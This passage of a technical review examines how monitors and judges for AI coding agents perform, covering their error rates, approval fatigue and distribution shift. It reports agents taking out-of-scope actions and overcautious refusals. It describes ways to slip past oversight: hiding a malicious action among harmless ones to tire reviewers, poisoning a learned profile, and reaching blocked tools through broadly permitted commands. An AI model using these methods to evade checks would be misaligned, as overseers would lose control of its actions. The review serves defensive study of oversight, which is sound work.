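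Codex had a different weakness, which came from its default. Its judge rates how well the user authorized an action and, separately, how risky the action is. In one run where the user had stated the limits, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorized. It blocked all 46 of these that it rated high-risk, but it approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk despite their poor authorization, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible. A company might want this leniency when nobody has said anything about the matter, but a user who has just written "only Alex's files" would not.

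Stating the limits also changed what the agents did. When all three agents reran the tasks with the added sentence, none attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) removed the statement of what the user had authorized from otherwise identical tasks, and Claude Code's rate of overeager behavior rose from 0.0% to 17.1%.

In these tests, each added sentence was always complete and correct because Yang and colleagues derived it from the answer key. Real users will forget a restriction or get one wrong, and the study didn't test how the judges perform when that happens.

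### The same operation with and without permission

A judge's ability to apply permissions is easier to measure when the judge can see all the evidence. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called AuthorizationPairs. Each of its fifty scenarios keeps the operation the same, such as a refund of a fixed amount to a fixed customer, and changes only the evidence of permission. For example, the employee's authority to issue refunds may be active in one version and revoked in another. Two versions of each scenario are permitted and two are forbidden, so a judge that always blocks or always allows gets half of them wrong.

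The researchers tested eight judges on 160 of these cases. The two that made no mistakes were Qwen3.5-27B, a general language model, and gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model built to apply written policies. Qwen3Guard, which screens text for a fixed set of harmful topics, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations. It is a default-allow monitor whose description of harm does not cover permission, and a forbidden refund contains no harmful content.

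A harder set consisted of 1,215 requests from public examples for two access-control systems, whose software can compute the correct answer. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1% of them, wrongly approving one and wrongly denying ten. Gpt-oss-safeguard wrongly denied 174 of the 767 requests it should have approved. In one of those denials, an employee named Diana had asked to see an expense claim she had submitted. The judge missed that her right to see it followed indirectly from having submitted it.

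Considered alongside the stress tests on coding agents, these scores suggest that a good model can apply written permissions accurately. Jing and colleagues gave the judge the policy, the request and the evidence together, but in a coding session the evidence may be spread over an hour of messages and tool results, or may not exist.

The benchmark also showed that a judge can look much safer than it is. The researchers asked a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, for a detailed answer in a set format. In one run, none of the 80 forbidden operations went ahead, which looks like perfect recall. But the judge had correctly denied only 22 of them. The software blocked the other 58 because the judge's answers were unusable. For the same reason, only ten of the 80 lawful operations went ahead. When the software forced the model to keep to the format, 71 lawful operations went ahead, and still no forbidden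 ones did.

Blocking when a review fails is sensible for a single action, but in a test it inflates recall, as the refusals by Claude Opus 5.5 did. The problem shows up in the false-positive rate, and the reasons for a judge's denials can also help detect it. *SudoBench* (2026), another benchmark for authorization, sorted 500 refusals by the model's stated reason. The reason was the missing authorization in 359 refusals and something unrelated in 50. The other 91 were ambiguous, often because the recorded response was incomplete.

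OpenAI already uses several monitors on each run of its internal agents, and adding a second judge is an obvious way to catch the first one's mistakes. Jing and colleagues calculated the effect of requiring two judges to approve each request. Qwen3.5-9B wrongly approved 261 requests on its own. Adding the much stronger Qwen3.5-27B blocked 260 of those, along with only eight lawful requests that Qwen3.5-9B had approved. Adding gpt-oss-safeguard to Qwen3.5-27B removed the one remaining wrong approval, but also blocked 171 lawful requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved.

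## False alarms and the people who review them

Anyone who receives a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. Calculating this requires the base rate as well as the monitor's recall and false-positive rate.

### From error rates to precision

Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. Of *N* actions, *bN* are harmful, and the monitor flags *rbN* of them. The remaining (1 − *b*)*N* are benign, and it flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Precision is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, so *N* cancels out:

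precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

As harmful actions become rarer, the number of correct flags falls in proportion, but the number of false alarms hardly changes because nearly all actions were already benign.

In Anthropic's tests, the judge in Claude Code's auto mode flagged 0.4% of benign actions and caught 83% of overeager ones. The tests don't provide a base rate, so this example assumes one harmful action for every 10,000 benign ones. Among those actions, the judge would raise 40 false alarms and catch 0.83 harmful actions on average, so about 2% of its flags would be correct (0.83 / 40.83). The judge's quick first pass alone would catch 93% of harmful actions, but it would raise 850 false alarms, and only about one flag in 900 would be correct.

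At this base rate, better recall would barely improve precision. A judge that caught every harmful action but still raised 40 false alarms would have a precision of 2.4%. Cutting the false alarms from 40 to 4, with recall unchanged, would raise precision to 17%. Half of the current judge's flags would be correct only if about one action in 200 were harmful, and a team whose agents did that much harm would probably stop using them.

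Axelsson applied this reasoning to intrusion detection in 2000, starting with a medical example. Suppose a test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick, because far more healthy people than sick people test positive. Most people guess a much higher number because they overlook how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

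Axelsson then imagined a computer site with a couple of dozen users and 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If a detector caught both and raised a false alarm on one benign event in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If it raised a false alarm on one benign event in 1,000, it would produce about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be correct. Axelsson wrote that by then no one would care when the alarm went off.

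No one had tested how many false alarms security staff would tolerate, so Axelsson relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and similar plants. These suggested that most operators no longer trust an alarm once half of its warnings are false. Anomaly detectors fell far short of a standard of one false alarm per 100,000 events, although Axelsson had few results to judge them by. The evidence on signature detectors was less clear.

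### The same arithmetic for a learned profile

The formula also works for whole runs. Agent-Sentry, the learned profile that Sequeira and colleagues built, blocked 94.3% of successful attacks and 4.9% of benign runs in its most prominent result. If attackers hijack 2% of 1,000 runs, the system blocks about 19 of the 20 hijacked runs and 48 of the 980 benign ones, for a precision of about 0.28.

Those rates are optimistic because they come from the runs used to fit the system. With the rule-based version's rates on unfamiliar requests, 95.0% and 20.9%, precision at the same attack rate is about 0.08. The assumed attack rate matters even more. If attackers hijack one run in 1,000, precision is below 0.02 even with the first, more favorable rates.

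Auto mode's 0.4% false alarm rate is per action and Agent-Sentry's 4.9% is per run, so the two can't be compared directly. If each benign action had an independent 0.4% chance of being flagged, a run with 100 reviewed actions would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰). In practice, false alarms probably cluster in certain runs, which would lower that chance. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include a denial by auto mode, but does not say how many of the denials were mistaken.

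### How a sandbox shortens the queue

A monitor raises fewer false alarms if it reviews fewer actions. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions that OpenAI's coding agent took inside the company. Auto-review examines only the agent's requests to leave the sandbox.

| What happened | Number of actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
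| Went to Auto-review, which approved them | 713 |
| Went to Auto-review, which denied them, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Went to Auto-review, which denied them, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Auto-review cut the number of requests that went to the user from 720 to three. The sandbox had already kept another 9,280 actions out of the review queue. A reviewer that flags 8.5% of benign actions, as auto mode's quick pass does, would raise about 850 false alarms if it reviewed all 10,000 actions and about 61 if it reviewed only the 720 requests. The second figure might be higher in practice, since requests to leave a sandbox probably look more suspicious than ordinary actions.

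A boundary can also raise the proportion of harmful actions among those left to review. Suppose again that one action in 10,000 is harmful, and that it is among the 720 that cross the boundary. A reviewer with the error rates of the full auto mode judge would raise about three false alarms, and its precision would be 22% instead of 2%. However, if the harmful action stays inside the sandbox, the reviewer never sees it, and all of the reviewer's flags are false alarms.

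Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved, which implies a false-positive rate of 0.9% only if all those requests were benign. Nobody checked this independently. If a user approved an upload of customer records without reading the request, and Auto-review refused it, the comparison would count this correct refusal as a false positive. A high approval rate also doesn't show that Auto-review misses few harmful actions, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

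OpenAI's 99.93% figure for all actions is even less informative about accuracy. It counts the 9,280 unreviewed actions as approved, so it measures how rarely the agent's actions are rejected.

### How carefully people read permission prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This alone doesn't prove that they are careless, because an attentive user would also approve nearly every request if nearly all were benign. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.99% of them. Users reject more of the agent's plans, 39%, but they may do so simply because they prefer another design.

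To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study but were not told which behavior it examined. They worked in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect.

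Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands, including 800 that testers had approved, and allowed six that testers had refused. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change with session length.

Anthropic ran this study on its own product and published it when making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because they weren't protecting their own code or customers. The commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier for auto mode to recognize than a deletion that is wrong only because the user meant something else. The study compared recall but didn't report how often testers or auto mode refused benign commands in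 the same sessions. It is good evidence that people miss obvious danger when clicking through prompts for somebody else's project, but 13.6% is a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands a worried engineer would catch on a production database.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the difference may partly reflect who used auto mode and for what.

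People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned tasks. Participants who decided whether to allow each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones.

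Several differences from Anthropic's study could explain the higher rate. More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so participants soon saw one worth refusing. The prompts described each action in plain language, and there were too few of them to cause much fatigue. Some of the approvals may also have been deliberate. Of the 34 participants in this group, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travelers would welcome, while only 12 let it read their bank transactions.

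Yan's other two groups suggest that cutting the number of prompts doesn't by itself make people more careful. In one, a model approved eight harmless actions and left ten to the participants, including all seven that were out of bounds. They blocked 53.9% of those seven. In the other group, participants first wrote their own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. They saw fewer prompts than the participants who decided on everything, but blocked only about 40% of the out-of-bounds actions. Most of those that went ahead did so because a participant approved them when asked.

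Developers' accounts show a similar gap between wanting control and exercising it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, about a third skim them, and a fifth approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, though most still paid more attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

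Developers who review code carefully may not be much more careful about approving their agents' actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to often approve actions this way (70%) than those who didn't (43%). They may have approved more of everything, although the difference remained when the researchers accounted for how often and how long each person had used agents. Developers who inspected code changes line by line were somewhat more careful about several of the riskier types of action.

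Part of the trouble is that approval prompts contain too little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but what it does depends on a script that the prompt doesn't show. If a default-deny monitor asks the user about this command because it is unrecognized, the user has no more information than the monitor had.

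### Broader rules and prompts switched off

Users who tire of prompts can stop them from appearing. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to permit some shell commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules permit every command, or every command for an interpreter such as Python, which permits almost as much. At some time, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

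Trębacz and colleagues found the same habits inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users permitted every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed the agent to start a copy of itself with safeguards turned off.

These choices change what a default-deny monitor flags. It may be designed to flag every unrecognized command, but after a few weeks of false alarms the user has declared most commands benign, so recall measured before those changes no longer applies. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve from fatigue. A monitor that learns from such approvals would add commands the user never really considered to its description of benign behavior.

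Some users regret letting agents' actions through automatically. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt hadn't made clear what the command would do to the files. Some reports involved both. People write such reports when something has gone wrong, so these numbers don't show how risky automatic approval is in general.

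### Alarms in security operations centers

Companies had trouble with too many alarms long before AI agents. Many have a security operations center, a team that watches the company's computers and investigates alarms. In 2013, new detection software at the American retailer Target flagged thieves' malware before they stole customers' card data. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that feature off.

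*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts this case and explains why such settings are common. Security teams see so many false alarms that they don't trust software to act on an alarm on its own, because it might disrupt the business. People who have learned to doubt the alarms then have to decide whether to act.

The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. The 99% in their title is one analyst's estimate, and it mostly covers what some interviewees called benign triggers. In these alarms, a rule matches exactly what it should, but the organization has a legitimate reason for the activity. For example, one company sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and each sale set off a database attack alarm because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The analysts couldn't turn the rule off because a real attack might use the same words.

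Under default-deny, false alarms are usually benign triggers, in which the monitor applies its rule correctly but the action is harmless. For example, a monitor may correctly flag an undeclared package as unrecognized, but the reviewer still has to find out whether the project needs it. More accurate matching won't remove such alarms, because the monitor lacks information about what is normal or permitted. Analysts said their own tools needed more of this information too. The analysts often lacked context about the networks they monitored, and sometimes wasted effort on false alarms because a colleague had changed something without telling them.

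In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analyze 115 million alerts from an American supercomputing center between 2018 and 2022. The center had nine security staff and received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. From 2020, software handled some alerts automatically. Only 0.01% of alerts were connected with successful attacks. At least 27% came from attacks that failed, and 49% were benign triggers.

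These alerts came from rules that describe suspicious events, so a default-allow monitor can overwhelm its reviewers too. Despite their volume, the alerts gave staff no way to detect four of the 11 successful attacks in that period. But the center's share of failed attacks is unlikely to resemble what a company sees from its own coding agents, because the center runs an open research network that people around the world try to break into every day.

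Analysts can judge alarms well when they have time. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations center real alarms from their own workplace and asked whether each indicated a real problem. The employees were right in 83% of cases, though they could rarely give a correct justification. The sample is small, and the employees knew that researchers were watching. Still, the contrast with Anthropic's testers suggests that attention and familiarity with the system matter a great deal, and someone approving dozens of commands in an afternoon has little of either.

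### When more review lets more harm through

If reviewers tire, a monitor that sends them more actions may stop less harm. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first *C* reviews. After that, its reliability drops by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%.

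With *C* = 25, the best policy sent the reviewer 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while sending everything let through 57%. Both miss rates are high because the monitor was poor at scoring such difficult actions. Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so the simulation shows only what would happen if people tired that way. Anthropic's testers did get worse as prompts accumulated, but they started at 17%, far from the simulation's perfect reviewer.

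An attacker could exploit a reviewer's fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, when the monitor sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one through 40% of the time. When the monitor sent 26%, the attack failed with fewer than about 100 harmless actions. Default-deny makes such an attack easier to prepare, because any harmless action the monitor doesn't recognize takes up some of the reviewer's attention.

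*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that two companies that sell agents, Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity, named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in submissions to a US government consultation. Microsoft argued in the same consultation that only actions with a higher impact or more uncertainty should go to a human reviewer. That would shorten the queue, but a monitor often can't judge the impact of an unfamiliar action, so it's unclear how many unrecognized actions would still need review.

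### When a false alarm costs only a retry

All of this applies only when a person reviews the flag. If the software blocks the action and the agent tries something else, nobody has to review it. Anthropic makes this argument for auto mode, where a false alarm "costs a single retry".

A formula from OpenAI helps to show how much difference this makes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, used it for an automated code reviewer, but it applies to monitors as well. Let *p* be the probability that a flag is correct, *S* the damage a correct flag prevents, *V* the cost of having a person check a flag, and *F* any further cost of a false alarm. The expected value of a flag is then:

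*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*

Suppose precision is 2%, as in the auto mode example. If a person checks every flag and false alarms do no other harm, flags are worthwhile only if the damage prevented is about 50 times the cost of a check. If the agent retries instead, *V* is zero and *F* is the cost of a retry. The monitor then causes about 48 unnecessary retries for each harmful action it stops, which is worthwhile if a retry takes ten seconds and the harmful action would have deleted a production database. A precision that would make a human reviewer give up can therefore be acceptable for a monitor that blocks automatically.

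The code reviewer, by contrast, writes comments for people to read, and Trębacz and colleagues accepted lower recall to make those comments more precise. They argued that developers will bypass a noisy tool, however good it is at finding bugs.

Retries don't remove people from the process entirely, because auto mode returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, twenty false alarms take about 5,000 reviewed actions on average, so few sessions would reach that limit through false alarms. At the quick pass's rate of 8.5%, they take about 235, so a long session could easily return to manual approval. Three blocks in a row may come sooner than these rates suggest, because an agent's second attempt often resembles its first and the judge may block it for the same reason.

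When a monitor blocks a benign action, the agent sometimes has no other way to do its job. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a system that checks coding agents' requests to the operating system. It normally combines a fixed list of permitted requests with a language model that decides the rest. In a test without the model, the system refused everything that was not on the list. No attacks succeeded, but the system also blocked every attempt to save changes to files, and in 19.14% of cycles the agent stopped requesting tools after repeated failures on benign actions. With the model in place, the list had settled 96.69% of decisions, but the few requests it left out included the ones the agent needed to finish its work.

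A false alarm that takes little time to get around is also easy to overlook. If an agent spends half a minute working around the same bad rule every day, the team may never find out unless they log refusals and read the logs. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they log or audit their agents' actions.

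## New tools, tasks and models

Most of the error rates so far come from agents similar to those the monitor's designers had in mind. But agents in use keep changing as teams connect new tools, assign different kinds of work, or replace the model with a newer one. Each of these changes can cause distribution shift, a difference between the behavior a monitor was built on and the behavior it is now applied to.

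Suppose the team with the failing test connects its agent to the company's ticket tracker. Neither of the monitor's descriptions mentions the tracker, so the monitor doesn't recognize anything the agent does there. A default-deny monitor flags the agent for reading a single ticket, while a default-allow monitor doesn't flag it even for closing four hundred.

If a share *u* of benign actions use new tools and the false-positive rate on the rest is *f*, default-deny's false-positive rate is *f*(1 − *u*) + *u*. With *f* at 1% and *u* at 10%, the rate rises from 1% to 10.9%. If a share *v* of harmful actions go through new tools and recall on the rest is *r*, default-allow's recall is *r*(1 − *v*). With *r* at 50% and *v* at 20%, recall falls from 50% to 40%.

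When behavior changes, the team will notice the extra false alarms from default-deny within hours, because there are about eleven times as many as before. Nobody will notice the recall lost under default-allow, because missed actions leave no trace in the queue.

A default-deny monitor can also fail silently. If the team permits all Python commands, the monitor won't flag an agent that reaches the tracker through a Python script. People who are tired of prompts about the tracker may also permit everything the agent can do in it, and the monitor then stops flagging the agent's actions there.

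The kind of change also matters. A new tool is easy to spot because its name isn't in the monitor's records. An agent given a new task may use familiar tools in a different order or on different targets. A new domain, such as medical records for an agent that used to handle email, usually brings both new tools and new tasks. A new model can change only the agent's habits, while the tools, instructions and tasks stay the same.

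### Two benchmarks and a range of detectors

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki tested several of these changes in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They first examined eleven published evaluations of similar detectors. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, far more than a company would expect among its own agents' runs. Six of the eleven included no test on data from a second source.

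They then ran their own tests on two benchmarks. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic runs in five domains: email, banking, web, coding and medicine. No two domains share any of its 103 tools. They also used AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Shi and colleagues tested Progent, taking recorded runs by five language models. An attack had succeeded in 2,294 of these runs, and 392 contained no attack.

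They trained five main detectors, each of which scores a finished run:

- The behavior detector uses ten features that don't name any tools, such as the length of the run and the number of different tools in it.
- The combined detector adds a count of how often the agent called each known tool.
- The sequence detector reads the tool names in order, along with the ten behavior features.
- The step detector converts the full text of each step into numbers with a language encoder.
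- The word detector counts words and word pairs in that text.

They also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt published by Meta that turns a language model into a judge. The judge receives the user's request and the agent's actions, but not the results of the tool calls. For each action, it decides whether the agent is pursuing a goal that the user didn't set. The judge was not trained on either benchmark.

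The researchers set each trained detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data, then kept it fixed. A company would have to do the same, since it can't tune the threshold on attacks that haven't happened yet. The judge followed its published rule, which flags a run if the judge flags any step in it.

### A good ranking with mostly false alerts

Zavrak scored rankings by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On AgentDrift, the combined detector scored 0.879, which looks respectable.

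But if 2% of runs are attacked, its precision is only 0.076. Out of 1,000 runs, it would flag about 203, 15 of them correctly. AUROC doesn't reflect this because it always compares one attacked run with one harmless run, no matter how rare attacks are.

Precision also depended on how closely the benign runs resembled attacks. AgentDrift includes some benign runs designed to be hard to distinguish from attacks, and the combined detector flagged 38.7% of these, compared with 11.8% of ordinary benign runs. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.117 when all the benign runs were ordinary and 0.039 when all were difficult. Two companies with the same detector and the same attack rate could therefore get very different numbers of false alarms.

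### What happened when tools became unfamiliar

Abbasi and colleagues found no clear change in AUROC when they tested the detectors on 35 tasks absent from training, with nothing else new. This seems to conflict with Zavrak's finding that a detector without access to the text did much worse on separate tasks.

This is probably because tasks within an AgentDrift domain all draw on one set of tools, so the new tasks still used familiar tools. In Zavrak's data, different tasks used different tools, so the tool names identified the task. A version that read the text lost less, falling from 0.992 to 0.891. The harm from a new task seems to depend on how much it changes what the detector reads. Agent-Sentry's tools also stayed the same, yet it blocked many more benign runs when the details were in a file rather than in the request.

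Abbasi and colleagues measured tool coverage, the share of an agent's tool calls that use tools the detector saw in training. To isolate the effect of new tools, they lowered coverage by hiding the names of randomly chosen tools during testing and changed nothing else. The table compares full coverage with zero coverage.

| Detector | AUROC, full coverage | AUROC, no coverage | False-positive rate, full coverage | False-positive rate, no coverage |
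|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Combined | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |
| Sequence, trained with some names hidden | 0.943 | 0.794 | 5–7% | 5–7% |

The ordinary sequence detector fell from best to worst among the first three detectors. The decline was gradual, and at about 50% coverage the combined detector had already lost its advantage over the behavior detector. With no coverage and a 2% attack rate, the sequence detector's precision could not exceed 3% even if it caught every attack.

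The last row shows the results of a simple fix called dropout. During training, the researchers replaced each tool name with an "unknown" marker one time in five, so the detector learned to work without the names. This kept the false-positive rate nearly flat as coverage fell, but the detector still ranked runs less well. Since it raised few extra false alarms, it probably missed more attacks.

### A default nobody chose

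None of these detectors had an instruction to treat new tools as dangerous. The combined detector did so because it standardizes each tool count before adding up the evidence. It subtracts the training average and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of spread.

Suppose training runs call a calendar tool twice on average, with a standard deviation of one (these figures are invented). Benign runs use the calendar more than attacked ones, so the detector has given this feature a weight of −0.4. A run with no calendar calls has a standardized count of (0 − 2)/1 = −2, which contributes −0.4 × −2 = +0.8 toward "attack", so the absence of a familiar tool counts as evidence of an attack.

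When every tool in a run is new, all the familiar tools are absent at once. In tests that left a whole domain out of training, Abbasi and colleagues calculated that this absence added between 1.65 and 1.90 to a run's log-odds of being an attack, which multiplies the odds by roughly five to seven. Every run in the new domain received the same addition, so their order didn't change, but many harmless runs rose above the unchanged threshold.

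The sequence detector had a different flaw with a similar effect. It represents any unknown tool by a placeholder, but no run in its training data contained an unknown tool, so it never learned what the placeholder should mean. Averaged over several training attempts, it flagged far too many harmless runs in three of the five new domains. The attempts differed only in their random starting values, but some produced detectors that flagged too much and others produced detectors that flagged too little, so the default for new tools depended partly on chance.

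These detectors learned from attacks as well as benign runs, so the results are only indirect evidence about pure default-deny. A list of permitted tools flags every new tool from the start rather than drifting toward doing so. The results are more of a warning about learned monitors whose designers have never decided how the monitor should treat an unfamiliar tool.

The step detector had no untrained placeholder, because its encoder can process the name of a tool it has never seen. It still failed in new domains. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 4.6% in medicine, 4.9% in coding and 10.6% on the web. Recall fell to 34.5% in banking and 62.0% in email, although the threshold was supposed to catch about 80% of attacks. A security team would have seen the extra alarms but not the missed attacks.

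Resetting the threshold for each new domain helped only partly. The researchers used 200 unlabeled runs from each domain to bring the number of alerts back to its old level. This lowered the combined detector's false-positive rate from 50–72% to 22–31%. But when they reset the sequence detector's threshold the same way, with attacks making up 2% of runs, its recall fell to 12–27%, so it missed most attacks even though the number of alerts was back to normal.

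### From one benchmark to another

The largest change was from AgentDrift to AgentDojo, where only 7.5% of tool calls used tools from the detectors' training data. No detector trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo's runs better than chance, with AUROC between 0.473 and 0.520. The combined detector flagged 22.4% of benign runs and 22.5% of hijacked ones, so its flags did not help tell them apart. The word detector had caught 76% of AgentDrift's attacks with no false alarms, but it flagged no runs on AgentDojo.

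AgentDojo itself wasn't too difficult, since the same kinds of detector had AUROCs between 0.741 and 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks. Some of the highest scores came from accidents in how the benchmarks were made. On AgentDrift, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of benign training runs and fewer than 5% of attacked ones. On AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in almost every hijacked run and in no benign run.

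The judge performed much better under the change. With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. It flagged 90.0% of hijacked runs but also 17.3% of benign ones, so at a 2% attack rate its precision would be 0.096. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, its precision would be 0.320 on AgentDojo but only 0.054 on AgentDrift. Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so the results on that benchmark may be inflated.

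Asking whether an action serves the user's request doesn't require a record of the tool, which may be why the judge transferred. Informative tool names do help, though. Hiding every tool name on AgentDrift lowered the judge's AUROC with Llama from 0.856 to 0.765.

A designer can also tell a judge model how to treat novelty. *MCPShield* (2026), which monitors the servers that supply an agent's tools and is unrelated to Zavrak's detector, uses a model to rate how far a server's behavior has drifted. Its prompt states that "changes alone are not malicious" and reserves high scores for risky side effects or behavior that conflicts with the tool's description. This is an explicit default-allow policy for change, and it can miss harmful behavior that the tool's description permits.

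AgentDrift is an extreme case because real domains usually share some tools. Its runs are also synthetic. When Abbasi and colleagues left out one group of AgentDojo tasks at a time, the combined detector did not consistently do worse than the behavior detector. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) also shows, in small tests, that a new domain need not cause false alarms. Its defense, ReDiR, was trained on file tasks and refused nothing unnecessarily in 30 benign tasks involving databases, terminals and the note-taking service Notion. MAGE, a competing defense, had no false alarms on file tasks but wrongly refused something in three of ten database tasks and two of ten terminal tasks. Thirty tasks are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of several percent for ReDiR.

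### The price of updating a profile

The obvious remedy for a profile that no longer fits is to update it. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) measures the burden of doing so for Praetor, a default-deny monitor for agents with fixed workflows.

Praetor learns only from benign runs. It records which tools the agent calls after each sequence of up to three calls, and what values the arguments take. It blocks any call that doesn't fit this profile. Dang built a profile from 400 runs of a customer service agent with 15 tools and tested it on 100 other runs. Two of these failed because Praetor blocked a necessary call. Rewording up to half of the test runs raised the failure rate to at most 4.2%, so ordinary variation in users' phrasing did little harm.

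New tools had a much larger effect. When Dang replaced a fifth of the agent's tools and left the profile unchanged, 24.0% of benign runs failed. After a person approved 350 new sequences of calls and the software added them to the profile, the failure rate fell to 3.8%.

Dang estimates that the approvals would take 8.75 hours of an analyst's time, or 90 seconds per sequence. That is manageable for a customer service agent whose tools change twice a year. A team that connects something new to its coding agent every week would probably give up. The test used only benign runs, so it doesn't show whether the 350 additions opened new paths for an attacker.

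Until the update is ready, new behavior may also distort the monitor's scores for familiar behavior. *Correcting False Alarms from Unseen* (2025) studied anomaly detectors for networks of connected items, as in online shopping, where new products keep appearing. New but normal items looked like anomalies to the detectors, and they also distorted the scores of familiar items. Monitors that score an action by its connections to other actions might have the same problem, although the study didn't include agents.

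### Learning harm as normal

A team can save the analyst's 8.75 hours by having software relearn the profile from last month's runs without review. Most of the false alarms will disappear. But if the agent spent the month closing tickets nobody had asked it to close, the new profile will permit that too, and the team will get no alert to show that the monitor is wrong.

An attacker can cause this deliberately by feeding the agent slightly malicious inputs while the profile is forming. Dang therefore recommends recording the initial runs in an isolated test environment with prepared requests, and adding new behavior to the profile only after a person approves it. Praetor also discards situations for which it has fewer than three recorded continuations. This may keep out a single lapse but not repeated ones, and it also discards rare legitimate work.

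*Cross-Evidence Authorization State Learning for Runtime Detection of Broken Object-Level Authorization* (Lin, Cheng and Mao, 2026) measured how much such safeguards matter in web applications. Its monitor observes traffic to learn which users may read or change which records. If it treated each successful request as proof of permission, an attacker who got through once would look authorized from then on. The monitor therefore quarantines doubtful evidence and requires at least two independent sources before it confirms a permission. Repeating the same request doesn't count as a second source.

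In tests on 64,400 synthetic requests, the monitor learned no unauthorized permissions. When the researchers removed either the quarantine or the check for independence, their measure of wrongly learned permissions rose from 0% to 100%. The full system caught every attack but flagged 33.65% of legitimate requests.

The same reasoning applies to agents. If an agent deletes a branch without an error, the server allowed the deletion, but the user may not have authorized it. Lin and colleagues also link each permission to the evidence for it, so the monitor can withdraw the permission if that evidence turns out to be bad. TraceAegis cannot do this because its profile can only grow.

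### A new model behind the same agent

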